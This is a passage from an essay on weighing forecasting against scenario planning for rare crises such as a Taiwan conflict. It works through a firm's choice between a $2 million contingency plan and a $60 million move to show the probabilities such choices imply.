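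Their case against forecasters also needs updating. It relies partly on Philip Tetlock's 2005 finding that political experts did worse than chance. Superforecasters have since done much better on questions a few months ahead, but too few of those questions were about rare disasters to show that forecasts of a Taiwan conflict are reliable.

The main objection to scenario planning is that somebody still has to decide how much to spend. Goodwin and Wright recommend protection such as spare capacity, options that a firm can scale up or down, and insurable investments. They acknowledge that nobody has worked out whether the benefits of preparing for every kind of crisis, as some advise, would justify the cost. They write that a reliable probability, even a very low one, would help because an organisation without one may commit the wrong amount of resources.

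The firm described earlier could buy a $2 million contingency plan or make a $60 million move. If its directors reject probabilities but buy the plan and refuse the move, they are acting as if the chance of conflict were between 1.3% and 23%. If the price of moving fell to $20 million and they still refused, they would be acting as if the chance were below 7.2%. They might as well discuss these probabilities openly. The British government's risk register already combines scenarios with rough probabilities.
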